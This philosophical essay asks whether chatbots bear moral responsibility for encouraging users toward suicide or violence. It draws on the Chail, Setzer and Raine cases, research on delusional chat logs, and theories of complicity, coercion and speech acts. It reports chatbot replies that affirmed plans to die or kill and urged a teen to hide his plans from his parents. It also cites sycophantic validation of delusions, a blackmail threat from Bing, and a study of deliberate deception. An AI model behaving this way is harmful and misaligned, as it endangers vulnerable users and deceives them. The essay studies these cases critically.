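# Can a chatbot be morally responsible for what it encourages people to do?

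## The cases, and what moral responsibility means

A chatbot is a product that lets people talk to a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, mostly for ordinary purposes. In a small number of conversations, though, chatbots have produced messages that seemed to approve of a user's plan to die or to kill, and some of those users went on to act. Philosophers, courts and lawmakers now ask who is responsible for such messages: the company, the user or, conceivably, the chatbot itself.

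Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, raised that last possibility in April 2026, when he opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. The state accuses Phoenix Ikner of killing two people and injuring five at Florida State University a year earlier. Prosecutors say their first review of his chat logs shows that he asked ChatGPT for advice before the shooting. Uthmeier said his prosecutors "would be charging them with murder" if it had been "a person on the other end of that screen", according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

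In that remark, Uthmeier compares ChatGPT to a person who typed the same messages. Such a person would have understood them, chosen to send them and been able to refuse. If the words alone make a speaker responsible, ChatGPT is as responsible as that person would have been. If responsibility comes from what a person brings to the words, we need to identify what that is and whether a chatbot has any of it. The press release of the same day, Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), leaves the matter open. It attributes "actions" to ChatGPT but raises the question of whether OpenAI is criminally responsible for them.

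OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT had given factual replies, of a kind available in public sources, and had not encouraged the crime. If that is right, there was no encouragement in the Florida case for anyone to be responsible for. Three other cases come closer to encouragement.

### Three cases

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty, and the sentencing judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before publishing his findings, so the facts are firmer than in the other two cases. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) records that Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, on 2 December and made a companion named Sarai. He told Sarai that he was an assassin and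 asked whether it still loved him. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, Sarai said it did not think so. Three days before the attempt, he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

Sarai had also told Chail that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that Chail abandoned the plan inside the castle grounds when he remembered this message. Anyone who blames Sarai for reassuring Chail therefore has to consider whether it also deserves credit for his surrender.

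Chail conceived the plan early in 2021, before he became psychotic and months before he opened the chatbot app. By Christmas he had lost touch with reality and expected to be united with Sarai after death, but the judge found his responsibility "still significant" and sentenced him to nine years' custody, beginning in hospital. How much difference Sarai made remains uncertain. Two of the psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but both saw a possible role for the chatbot. The one who thought he was psychotic described him as particularly vulnerable to its encouragement, and the other accepted that its support may have reinforced his intentions.

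Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent long hours on Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, and grown attached to a persona that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), her complaint says that he died moments after telling the persona he would "come home right now". Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, adds that the persona had asked him to come home, and that the system had repeatedly steered their conversations back to suicide.

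These remain allegations. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the Washington think tank AEI, treats them as such and stresses that the exchange took place during role-play. The role-play matters because the words "come home" do not mention death, so a reader has to know what the two had been pretending to tell what the words invited. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits over mental health crises, on terms it has not disclosed, according to the journalist McHugh (2026) in *When The AI Says To Kill*, but a settlement does not establish that the allegations are true.

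Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. According to Courthouse News, his parents allege that ChatGPT became a "suicide coach" that affirmed his despair and helped him plan his death. McHugh writes that ChatGPT at first urged him to seek support but later stopped. She also cites a message from the court filing in which ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only what Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen the worst and was still his friend. When Adam wrote that he wanted his parents to notice what he was planning and stop him, ChatGPT advised him not to let them see.

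In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint used selected portions of the chats that need more context. This objection concerns the selection of the messages, not their authenticity. In its court filing, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, that he reported suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's and OpenAI's accounts are surprisingly compatible, because months of chat can contain both a hundred referrals to a helpline and the messages that the parents quote. No trial had tested either account by the summer of 2026. A San Francisco judge had grouped the case with a dozen others, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT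 caused suicides* (2026) reported. In August, the court was still appointing lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Most people would think a friend who begged someone to live and then helped him plan his death was two-faced or unwell. When a chatbot does both, the explanation is how it generates text.

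A model starts as an enormous collection of numbers that encode nothing useful. In pretraining, engineers run text through it in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually did. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of writing in the same style, including a love letter, a threat or a helpline leaflet.

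A model in that state continues text but does not yet reliably respond to what people ask, so companies train it further. In the best-known method, people mark the better of two replies, and the training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Companies also use this stage to teach the model to refuse some requests, and to make it likely to suggest professional help when a user talks about suicide.

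The rest happens during the conversation. The company places instructions ahead of the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. A description of the persona may follow, then notes that the product has saved from earlier conversations, then everything the two sides have written so far. The model takes all of this as one long text and computes

P(next token | instructions, persona, memory, conversation so far),

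that is, the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. The software draws one token at random in accordance with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the reply is complete. Many current models generate a stretch of reasoning before the reply, by the same process.

Because of this random draw, which engineers call sampling, the same message can get different replies. Suppose a message leads to a helpline referral 97 times in 100. If a thousand users send it, about thirty will get a different reply, although no one at the company decided that they should.

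Authorship is correspondingly hard to assign. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues point out that the company chooses the initial personality, can forbid subjects and can change the product after release, while the user's messages strongly influence the replies. They compare the conversation to a work of fiction that both sides extend as they go. One of their examples is a woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo and specified his temperament. ChatGPT, writing as Leo, then introduced two other lovers. They were based on fantasies she had described, but neither she nor OpenAI had written them.

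The same process produces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. People who compare replies often prefer the one that takes their side, so training on their preferences makes agreement more likely. Earlier messages in a conversation also influence the next one, so if a devoted companion has gone along with a plan for fifty messages, the fifty-first will probably go along with it too. Replika ran on an older generation of models in 2021, but the pattern fits the replies Chail received. A loving companion in a story might write both "this will be all right" and "your purpose is to live", in answer to different prompts.

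The Raines' lawsuit describes ChatGPT's sycophancy as deliberate. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, it alleges that ChatGPT was working as designed, "to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed". The training mechanism alone doesn't establish intent, because training a model on approval can make it flatter people even if nobody wanted it to. However, a company that didn't want this result may still have had good reason to expect it.

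### What "responsible" means

When OpenAI says that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death, it is talking about causal responsibility. Uthmeier wants to know whether a company has committed a crime, which is a question of legal responsibility. Black ice is causally responsible for a crash if the car would not have skidded without it, but nobody blames the ice. Someone is morally responsible for an act if their relation to it can make praise or blame deserved or fitting, as blame is if the driver was reading his messages. Legal responsibility is what a legal system assigns, and it need not follow moral responsibility. An employer may have to pay for a crash that its careful hiring could not have prevented, while a man who breaks a promise to visit his dying father is not legally responsible for doing so. Responsibility can also be a duty to see to something from now on, such as a lifeguard's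 responsibility for swimmers before anyone is in trouble.

Chatbots, too, can have one of these kinds of responsibility without another. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, has described the chatbot as "capable of harm but lacking in legal responsibility". Allen (2025) takes up this phrase in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism*. Hall's description combines a causal claim with a legal one, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot is morally responsible, since the law could be wrong to leave chatbots out, or right for reasons of convenience.

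Most theorists set at least two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*. Under the control condition, the person must have had the right sort of control over the act. A cashier who empties the till with a gun at her head lacks it. Addiction is a harder case because it seems to impair control without removing it. Most people with addictions will hold back when a police officer is standing beside them, and many stay sober for weeks at a time, though philosophers have often described their desires as irresistible. Courts have to quantify such impairment. On the main charge against Chail, Hilliard took fourteen months off the sentence for mental disorder.

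The epistemic condition requires that the person knew what they were doing and what made it right or wrong. Ignorance excuses them only if it is not their own fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who transfuses blood of the wrong type. If she didn't check the chart because she was late for golf, her ignorance does not excuse her. If she checked it and a rare laboratory error had put the wrong type on it, she is plausibly blameless, even though the patient suffers just as much.

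Even when someone meets both conditions, we still have to ask in what sense they are responsible. Philosophers including Gary Watson and David Shoemaker have drawn distinctions that yield three senses. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses who they are. A man who sneers at waiters whenever his boss is out of the room shows something about himself, but a man whose tic makes him shout an insult does not. Someone is answerable for an act if others can properly ask for their reasons. We can ask a colleague for her reasons for voting against a promotion, but it makes no sense to ask for her reasons for having hiccups. Accountability goes further and makes blame or sanction appropriate, as when a friend passes on a secret and the person he betrayed resents it and expects an apology. The three senses don't always apply together. When a seven-year-old lies about a broken window, her parents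 can ask her why she lied, and the lie may be in character, but the full resentment due to an adult would be out of place.

### The shape of the argument

Most arguments that a chatbot bears no responsibility for what it encourages share a form:

1. To be morally responsible for encouraging someone, one must have X.
2. A chatbot lacks X.
3. So a chatbot is not morally responsible for encouraging anyone.

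Proposed requirements for moral responsibility include an act of one's own, an intention, control, moral understanding and fitness to be blamed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show why some such requirement is needed. A program that plays the video game Space Invaders adjusts its moves to reach its goal, and in a thin sense it knows which moves are available and which are likely to work. It arguably meets the conditions of control and knowledge. Yet nobody thinks it deserves praise for saving the Earth's cities from the aliens, even within the game. The entry considers several things it may lack, including long-term projects, a sense of right and wrong, consciousness, and control over its own aims.

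One way to resist the argument is to deny that responsibility requires X. Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas give the example of Randy, a philosopher who promises to pick up some bourbon on the way to work, starts thinking about a paper and drives past the shop. He neither decided nor intended to break his promise, but it seems right that he should apologise. If so, intention is not necessary for every kind of responsibility, and anyone who thinks it necessary for encouragement has to explain why encouragement is different. Other requirements are too demanding. If people were responsible only when their aims came from their own earlier choices, those choices would need aims that came from still earlier ones, and no human being would qualify either. It is also hard to say why consciousness should matter. One influential answer is that consciousness spreads information throughout the mind, so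 that a person can respond to many reasons at once. If that is the whole answer, a system that spread information equally widely without being conscious would have what responsibility needs.

The other way is to deny that chatbots lack X, and whether they lack it may vary from one system to another. The Space Invaders program has no concept of fairness or cruelty. A model trained on much of what people have written about right and wrong can explain at length why it is wrong to urge a desperate boy to die, so we would need an argument to show that this ability falls short of moral understanding. But defeating one version of the argument would not show that the chatbot is responsible, since it might lack something else that responsibility requires.

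## What encouragement is, and how it differs from information, incitement and coercion

The encouragement that people blame one another for consists of words or conduct that strengthen another person's resolve to do something, which that person then chooses to do. Resolve is how firmly someone has settled on a course of action, and a person can have the knowledge and tools to do something but lack the resolve. "Encourage" also has a broader sense, as when low interest rates encourage borrowing, but nobody blames the rates for that.

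This definition describes an effect on the listener, who still makes the choice. It doesn't mention the speaker's state of mind, because requiring a purpose might rule out chatbots before the argument begins.

Other ways of contributing to what someone does are easy to confuse with encouragement. Suppose a farmer has sacked Tom, who now talks about burning down the farmer's barn. An acquaintance could do any of the following:

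| Act | What the acquaintance does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Mentions that the barn is empty on Sundays | What Tom knows |
| Advising | Tells him what she thinks he has most reason to do | The reasons he weighs |
| Assisting | Lends him a can of petrol | What he is able to do |
| Encouraging | Tells him, when he is half decided, that he has the nerve for it | How firm his resolve is |
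| Inciting | Stirs him up to do it when he had only been grumbling | Whether he has the aim at all |
| Manipulating | Invents a story that the farmer laughs about him | His judgement, by a trick |
| Coercing | Threatens to expose his affair unless he does it | The price of refusing |

One remark can do several of these things. If Tom was holding back only for fear of hurting someone, telling him the barn is empty will strengthen his resolve as well as inform him. So if ChatGPT gave only factual replies in the Florida case, as OpenAI argues in its defence, encouragement is less likely but still possible. McHugh asked ChatGPT a similar question. In April 2026 it described the kinds of evidence a hired killer would have to worry about, and in July it refused every version of the question. The April reply gave information that would have helped a real killer, but it did not recommend killing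 anyone.

Encouragement can also come without any information or help. The family of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old mother who died on an Alabama interstate, allege that when she brought up suicide, ChatGPT called it "surrender" and said it was holy. If this is true, the message made the act easier to choose by describing it in favorable terms.

Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with Words*, argues that giving moral advice means inviting someone to think through their reasons, for their own sake, without demanding that they comply. Someone who encourages, by contrast, may want the listener to stop deliberating. Incitement is closer to encouragement, but the word suggests that the speaker stirred up an aim that was weak or absent, and people mainly use it for wrongful acts. Chail had planned his attack for months before he met Sarai, so Sarai could have encouraged him but could hardly have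 incited him in this sense.

### A harm that comes through someone else's choice

If Tom's acquaintance had set the fire herself, her wrong would be obvious. But she only talked, and Tom could have ignored her. Lawyers have traditionally held that a free choice breaks the chain of causation. Someone who leaves a rake on a dark path causes the next walker's fall, but someone who gives a friend reasons to jump off a wall doesn't cause the jump, because the friend chooses it. On this view, Tom's acquaintance did not burn the barn. She is guilty by complicity, because Tom is guilty and she had a part in what he did.

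The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued, on the contrary, that one person can cause another's voluntary act. Ordinary speech supports him. People say that an insult made a man lash out, or that a phone call got a brother to come home for Christmas. Both views accept that an encourager affects the outcome by affecting what someone else does, but they differ on whether to call that causing. This dispute bears on OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. If the company means that he would have died anyway, that is a factual claim, to be judged on the evidence. If it means only that the choice was his, the same is true in nearly every case of encouragement, including those where the encourager deserves blame.

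Sometimes an encourager makes no difference. If two hundred people cheer on a man who is kicking someone on the ground, together they strengthen his resolve, but he would go on kicking if any one of them fell silent. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people are accountable for a wrong in which they intentionally take part, whether or not their own part affected the result. Mellema (2011), in *Legal versus Moral Complicity*, names Kutz as the exception among legal scholars, who had largely ignored the moral side of complicity. Mellema argues that moral complicity extends further than legal complicity, unless only consequences matter.

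If Kutz is right, doubts about how much Sarai influenced Chail need not excuse whoever encouraged him. Kutz's account, though, relies on intentional participation rather than influence. Chatbots can plainly affect what people do, but it is much less clear that they can intentionally take part in anything.

Suicide does not fit the theory of complicity well. An accomplice shares in someone else's wrong, and few people would say that a desperate boy who kills himself has committed one. Anyone who urges him on wrongs him directly, by endangering his life when he is least able to protect it. The less control he has over the choice, the worse that wrong is. In Tom's case, by contrast, the acquaintance counts as an accomplice only if burning the barn was really Tom's choice.

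### What an encourager intends

An encourager may intend to strengthen the other person's resolve, and may intend that the deed be done. These intentions usually go together, but either can exist without the other. An undercover officer who tells a would-be bomber to keep his nerve intends to strengthen the bomber's resolve, but also to arrest him before the bomb goes off. A man who gives petrol to an arsonist because he wants the barn gone intends the fire, but has no reason to strengthen the arsonist's resolve if the arsonist made up his mind long ago.

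Some people encourage an act without intending to bring it about or to strengthen anyone's resolve to do it. For example, a friend who badly wants to be liked might call every plan brilliant, including a plan to drive home drunk. We still blame him if he heard the plan and should have known what his enthusiasm might do. He is the closest human parallel to a sycophantic chatbot, but we blame him only if he was able to understand what he heard.

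Criminal law generally requires an accomplice's help or encouragement to be intentional. The American legal scholar Sanford Kadish finds three considerations behind this rule: culpability, the danger of exposing lawful activities to too much legal risk, and an ethic of individualism and self-determination. The risk to lawful activities explains why a hardware shop need not question everyone who buys a crowbar, but it doesn't settle whether a shopkeeper deserves blame for selling one after guessing that it was for a burglary. Individualism is more relevant to morality because it makes adults responsible for their own choices. However, it assumes a person who can choose for himself, and Setzer was 14, Raine was 16 and Chail was psychotic. The legal rule is therefore weak evidence that moral responsibility for encouragement always requires intention.

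### From Michelle Carter to a parrot

Conrad Roy, aged 18, died by suicide in Massachusetts in July 2014. His relationship with Michelle Carter, who was 17, had been almost entirely by text and phone. Their messages appear in the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' decision in *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (2019). At first Carter urged Roy to get professional help, much as ChatGPT did with Adam Raine, and suggested that he join her at a hospital where she was going for treatment. After he refused, she helped him plan his death, told him that his family would accept it and scolded him for putting it off. When he hesitated for his family's sake, she answered that people who kill themselves "don't think this much". On the last evening he became frightened and got out of the truck in which he was dying. Carter later told a friend that she had told him over the phone to get back in. He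 got back in, and she did not call anyone.

Her planning was assistance. The rest was encouragement on any definition, and she seems to have had both of the intentions an encourager can have. She told her friend that she could not let him go on living as he was, which sounds as if she was acting for his sake. But she also wanted him to comply, so in Kim's terms this was no longer advice. Her conviction did not require proof that she intended his death, because the charge was involuntary manslaughter, for which wanton or reckless conduct was enough.

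In 1993, James Perry murdered three people for money. According to McHugh, he followed at least 20 instructions from the book *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*. A representative of the victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting murder, and Paladin settled for an undisclosed sum in the millions. The book certainly assisted Perry. It may also have encouraged him, since he had never killed anyone and a manual can make killing look like a trade that anyone can learn. But McHugh calls the book an inert object. It could not adapt to its reader, so any encouragement Perry found in it was there for every other buyer too.

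Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) ends with its lovesick hero's suicide, and contemporaries blamed the book for copycat deaths. If a reader took courage from Werther's example, the novel strengthened that reader's resolve to die, although Goethe had neither of Carter's intentions.

When an actress playing Lady Macbeth urges Macbeth to murder the king, she isn't encouraging anyone, because both actors are pretending and there is no resolve to strengthen. But if she notices one night that her partner has a real knife and means to use it, and she carries on with her lines, she is encouraging a murder with the same words. The chatbot's request that Setzer "come home" was also part of a role-play. Whether it was harmless depends on whether he was still pretending, and a 14-year-old who has spent long hours in a story may have stopped.

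Finally, if a parrot squawks "do it" at a man on a ledge and this strengthens his resolve, the parrot has encouraged him in the sense defined above. But the parrot would have said the same thing to anyone, and we would blame only an owner who had taught it the phrase and put the cage there on purpose.

The parrot and the novel can both meet the definition, so encouraging someone is not enough to deserve blame. Unlike them, Carter answered each of Roy's doubts as he raised it, and she meant to. A chatbot can also answer a user's doubts as they are raised, but whether it can mean to do anything is disputed.

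### Could a conversation be coercion?

In an earlier ruling in Carter's case, the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts described a "coercive quality" in her words, which it thought had overwhelmed whatever willpower Roy had left. Carter could not be an accomplice, because Roy had committed no crime, but her words could count as a cause of his death if they overcame his will. The trial judge then found that her messages from 30 June to 12 July were reckless but did not cause the death, and that her order to get back in and her failure to call for help did cause it.

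Philosophers usually mean something stricter by coercion. Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines it as the use of force or threats to control what a person does, and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. The label affects how much blame is left for the person who acts, since coercion normally excuses, at least in part. The best-known analysis is Robert Nozick's, from 1969. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q if and only if:

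1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to this claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly in order to make that consequence less likely.

A robber threatens to hurt people if they keep their wallets. One of Carter's texts comes close to this pattern. She told Roy to go ahead "or I'm gonna get you help", so the stated consequence of staying alive was the help he had been refusing. Whether this was a threat depends on the baseline, because carrying out a threat has to leave someone worse off than some normal state of affairs. Help was a penalty when measured against what Roy wanted. But the philosopher Alan Wertheimer measures against how well off the person ought to be, and getting help would not have left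 Roy worse off than that. Carter's order to get back into the truck, which the judge found fatal, came with no stated consequence, so on Nozick's account it was not coercion, however much pressure it put on a fragile person.

Jay Edelson, the lawyer for Adam Raine's parents, told McHugh that ChatGPT's conduct was "essentially more like coercion". He argued that it pushed people into doing things they would not otherwise have done by validating and intensifying what they said. But ordinary persuasion does that too, and the messages in the complaint contain no threat. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, quote several in which ChatGPT assures Adam that it is still there and is not going anywhere. A promise to stay whatever happens does not meet Nozick's third condition, though a threat to leave if Adam talked to his mother would, and a lonely user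 might well find such a threat credible.

Edelson could put more weight on Adam's isolation. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagines a destitute woman on an island whose only job offer pays very little. The offer improves her position, but Zimmerman calls it coercive if the employer has also kept her there by stopping anyone from building boats, because she would otherwise have had something better. Roine and colleagues quote a message in which ChatGPT told Adam that it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother. A chatbot that talks a boy out of confiding in his family and then offers itself as his confidant is somewhat like that employer, though the islander cannot leave and Adam could still have spoken to his parents. Talking someone out of his alternatives is closer to manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from coercion. That doesn't excuse it,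 because manipulation can also undermine a choice, especially a 16-year-old's.

Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults and coercion, gave McHugh a different reason for doubt. He said that coercion in law requires intent, which AI cannot have, at least for now. Nozick's first condition likewise requires an aim. Kunz's argument depends on his claim about AI, but even if that claim were wrong, Edelson's case would still lack a threat. Kunz himself sees the resemblance to cults in the people who build AI, many of whom, he thinks, believe that the rules do not apply to them.

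### What chatbots do in harmful conversations

Complaints contain the messages lawyers chose. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses much fuller records, with 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm, by their own or their families' account. The researchers used a language model to apply 28 codes, labels for things such as a user's delusion or a chatbot's claim to have feelings. Two researchers then checked every message the model had labelled as a suicidal or violent thought, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. The rates below show how often each kind of response appeared at least once in the next three messages.

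| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

In one passage, Moore and colleagues instead put the rate of encouragement after violent thoughts at 17%. This looks like a slip, with the rate for discouraging violence given by mistake. Their online summary gives 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement, and the arithmetic is consistent with those figures. The published rates include a small statistical adjustment, roughly equivalent to adding two observations. Without it, the chatbot responded to 28 of the 82 violent messages with encouragement and 14 with discouragement, so it did neither in at least 40 cases.

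One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her at his side. The reply gave him no useful information about how to attack anyone, but it treated killing as a reasonable next step. If it made him more determined, it was encouragement in the strict sense. Not every reply behind the 33.3% is like this one, because the same code covers instructions and tactical guidance, which are assistance.

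The figure may also be too high. The researchers checked each of the users' violent messages, but only a sample of the chatbot's replies. Of ten replies that the model had labelled as facilitating violence, a majority of human raters agreed with the label on three. If that held for all 28, only eight or nine would remain, although ten replies are too few for a firm correction. The label for discouraging violence did equally badly, so it is hard to say how the balance between the two would change.

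The rates also don't describe chatbot users in general. The participants had volunteered because something had gone wrong, and many came from a support group, so their chats probably overstate the risk to ordinary users. Only two of the 19 sent more than four of the violent messages, so a few conversations may have a large effect on the result. According to Futurism, Moore described such conversations as "edge cases" even within this group. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of the messages came from chats with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The codes record what the chatbot wrote, not how it affected anyone's resolve. The study is good evidence that chatbots sometimes produce encouraging words for people in crisis, but it is poor evidence of how often they do so.

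To explain how such conversations develop, Roine and colleagues read a handful of transcripts and court excerpts as literary critics would. They compare the chatbot to an improvising actor following the "yes, and" rule, which is to accept whatever a partner offers and add to it. Improvisers also create tension, but the researchers think chatbots keep validating the user, so the rule becomes "yes, and yes". They argue that chatbots also cast the user in familiar plots, such as the misunderstood loner with one true friend, and that these plots can cut the user off from other people. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 17 of the 19 users received at least five messages coded as claiming a special connection that others lacked.

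Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, came to believe over three weeks in May 2025 that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. When he doubted it because he had never finished high school, ChatGPT cited Faraday and Leonardo as counterexamples. When the agencies he had warned about his discovery did not respond, it told him that a security agency was probably watching him. ChatGPT was affirming the story the two had built up, even when Brooks questioned it. This was more than agreement, since agreeing with his doubts might have ended the delusion. Its alleged advice to Adam Raine, who wanted his parents to notice and stop him, follows the same pattern.

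Roine and colleagues attribute it to training that maximises engagement. Reading transcripts closely can't establish that, because ordinary sycophancy could produce similar replies. They acknowledge that lawyers selected the court excerpts to support a case, and that Brooks, who now campaigns on the issue, has probably selected from his chats too.

Even in these excerpts, the pressure is not always like Carter's. Zane Shamblin, aged 23, died by suicide in July 2025 after a long night of messages with ChatGPT. According to his family's complaint, it praised his farewell note and asked whether he was ready or wanted to wait a little longer. Carter treated each delay as a broken promise, whereas ChatGPT, by the family's account, gave Shamblin the option of waiting but was also ready to support him in dying.

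## Whether a chatbot's words are acts of its own

Urging someone to do something is different from making sounds that lead them to do it. Michelle Carter urged Conrad Roy to die, but a parrot that squawks "do it" doesn't urge anyone, even if a man on a ledge hears it and jumps. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin developed a vocabulary for this difference in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), and people debating whether chatbots do anything with words still rely on it.

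### Saying, urging and persuading

Suppose Tom is thinking of burning down the farmer's barn, and his acquaintance tells him, "You've got the nerve for it." Austin would describe what she does at three levels. She utters words that mean Tom is brave enough to do it (the locutionary act). In uttering them, she urges him to do it (the illocutionary act, or speech act). By urging him, she makes him more determined (the perlocutionary act). If she said the same sentence with a sneer, she would be taunting him instead. If Tom only laughed, she would have urged him without making him more determined.

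The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives a rough test for telling a speech act from its effect. I can urge you by saying "I hereby urge you to shut the door", but I can't persuade you by saying "I hereby persuade you". Urging typically aims at a resolution to act, whether or not it produces one. Encouragement is defined by its influence on someone's resolve, so it is an effect in Austin's scheme. Whether Sarai encouraged Chail depends on how its words affected his resolve, but whether it urged him also depends on facts about Sarai.

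Many philosophers think that urging requires what Paul Grice called speaker meaning. A woman who looks at her watch means something by it if she is letting her husband know that they should leave, but not if she only wants to know the time. A man who mumbles in his sleep that he hereby promises to climb the Eiffel Tower has promised nothing, even though he used the right words. A chatbot's words might likewise be well formed without being anyone's act.

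### Can a model aim at someone's mind?

The philosopher Justin Tiehen argues that models can't mean anything in Grice's sense. The argument of Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, runs as follows:

1. A system that learns only from statistical associations, with no causal assumptions built in, cannot come to understand causes.
2. Large language models learn in this way.
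3. Understanding beliefs, desires and intentions requires understanding causes.
4. Performing a speech act requires an intention about the hearer's mind.
5. So large language models cannot perform speech acts.

The first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that a day was 71% more likely to be rainy when the local church had held prayers for rain during the month before. Perhaps the prayers worked. The researchers who analysed the records think instead that droughts moved people to pray and also tended to end in rain. If so, in Pearl's notation,

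P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain),

where "do" means that someone makes the prayer happen instead of just observing it. The correlation fits both explanations, so a system that had only the correlation could not tell which was true.

Step 3 relies on a widely held account of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to people and so predict what they will do. On this account, people know what fear is by knowing that danger causes it and that it causes people to run, so nobody could have the concept of fear without a grasp of causes.

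Step 4 comes from Grice and P. F. Strawson. Tom's acquaintance wants to strengthen his resolve, and she wants this to happen partly because he recognises that she wants it. She therefore has to think about what Tom thinks about her thoughts. Tiehen denies that models have intentions about minds, but leaves open whether they have other kinds of intentions. He imagines a church in Murcia using a chatbot to answer prayer requests. The chatbot could learn to write "Please God, make it rain" whenever someone mentioned a drought, but he calls it a "prayer parrot" because it would have no idea that anyone might hear and respond.

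The obvious objection to Tiehen's argument is that models do well on tests of theory of mind. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look. GPT-4, released in 2023, passed a version about a file in a shared Dropbox folder. Researchers led by Winnie Street also gave it questions about beliefs nested six deep, of the form "I know that you believe that I want you to imagine…". It got 93% right, compared with 82% for human adults. Tiehen admits that such results, taken at face value, would refute his argument.

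He replies first that models could pass the tests in a different way from children. A child can't see pain and has to infer it as the hidden cause of crying. For a model, the word "pain" appears near the word "crying" in countless sentences, and it can learn how such words go together and use that to answer the questions. Second, he argues that a system with a real theory of mind would constantly use it to get what it wanted, by lying, pleading and threatening. Microsoft's Bing chatbot did tell the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023 that it could blackmail him, but it never followed this up.

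The first part shows how a model might pass without understanding minds, but not that models do pass that way. The second assumes that models have goals that manipulation would serve. A system that understood people perfectly but wanted nothing from them wouldn't manipulate them either. Tiehen's examples are also from 2023. He accepts that regular deception would be strong evidence against his view, and that a 2024 experiment in which models appeared to deceive people on purpose is relevant.

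The causal steps look weaker still. Tiehen assumes Pearl's view, while acknowledging that some researchers reject it. The Murcia records are passive observations, but much of what people write describes interventions, from drug trials to what happened when a toddler pulled the cat's tail. Training on human approval is even closer to intervention. The model produces a reply, a person reacts and the training adjusts the model in response, which is more like trying something and seeing what happens than reading church records. Models may still not understand causes, but the limits of passive data are no longer enough to show that they can't.

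### Speech acts without intentions

The requirement that a speaker have intentions is also open to challenge. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens considers emails containing promises, orders or job offers. Recipients can no longer be sure that a human wrote them. If only a speaker with intentions can make a job offer, the recipient can't be sure she has one, and much of office life stops working. Cousens would rather give up the requirement. On this proposal, an utterance counts as a promise, an order or an offer because of what it adds to the "conversational score", the philosopher David Lewis's name for a running record of what the participants can take for granted and have committed themselves to.

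When Sarai replied that it would be all right to go after the target early, the conversation could continue as if that question had been settled. On Cousens's view, this may be enough to make the reply a reassurance, regardless of what, if anything, was happening inside Replika.

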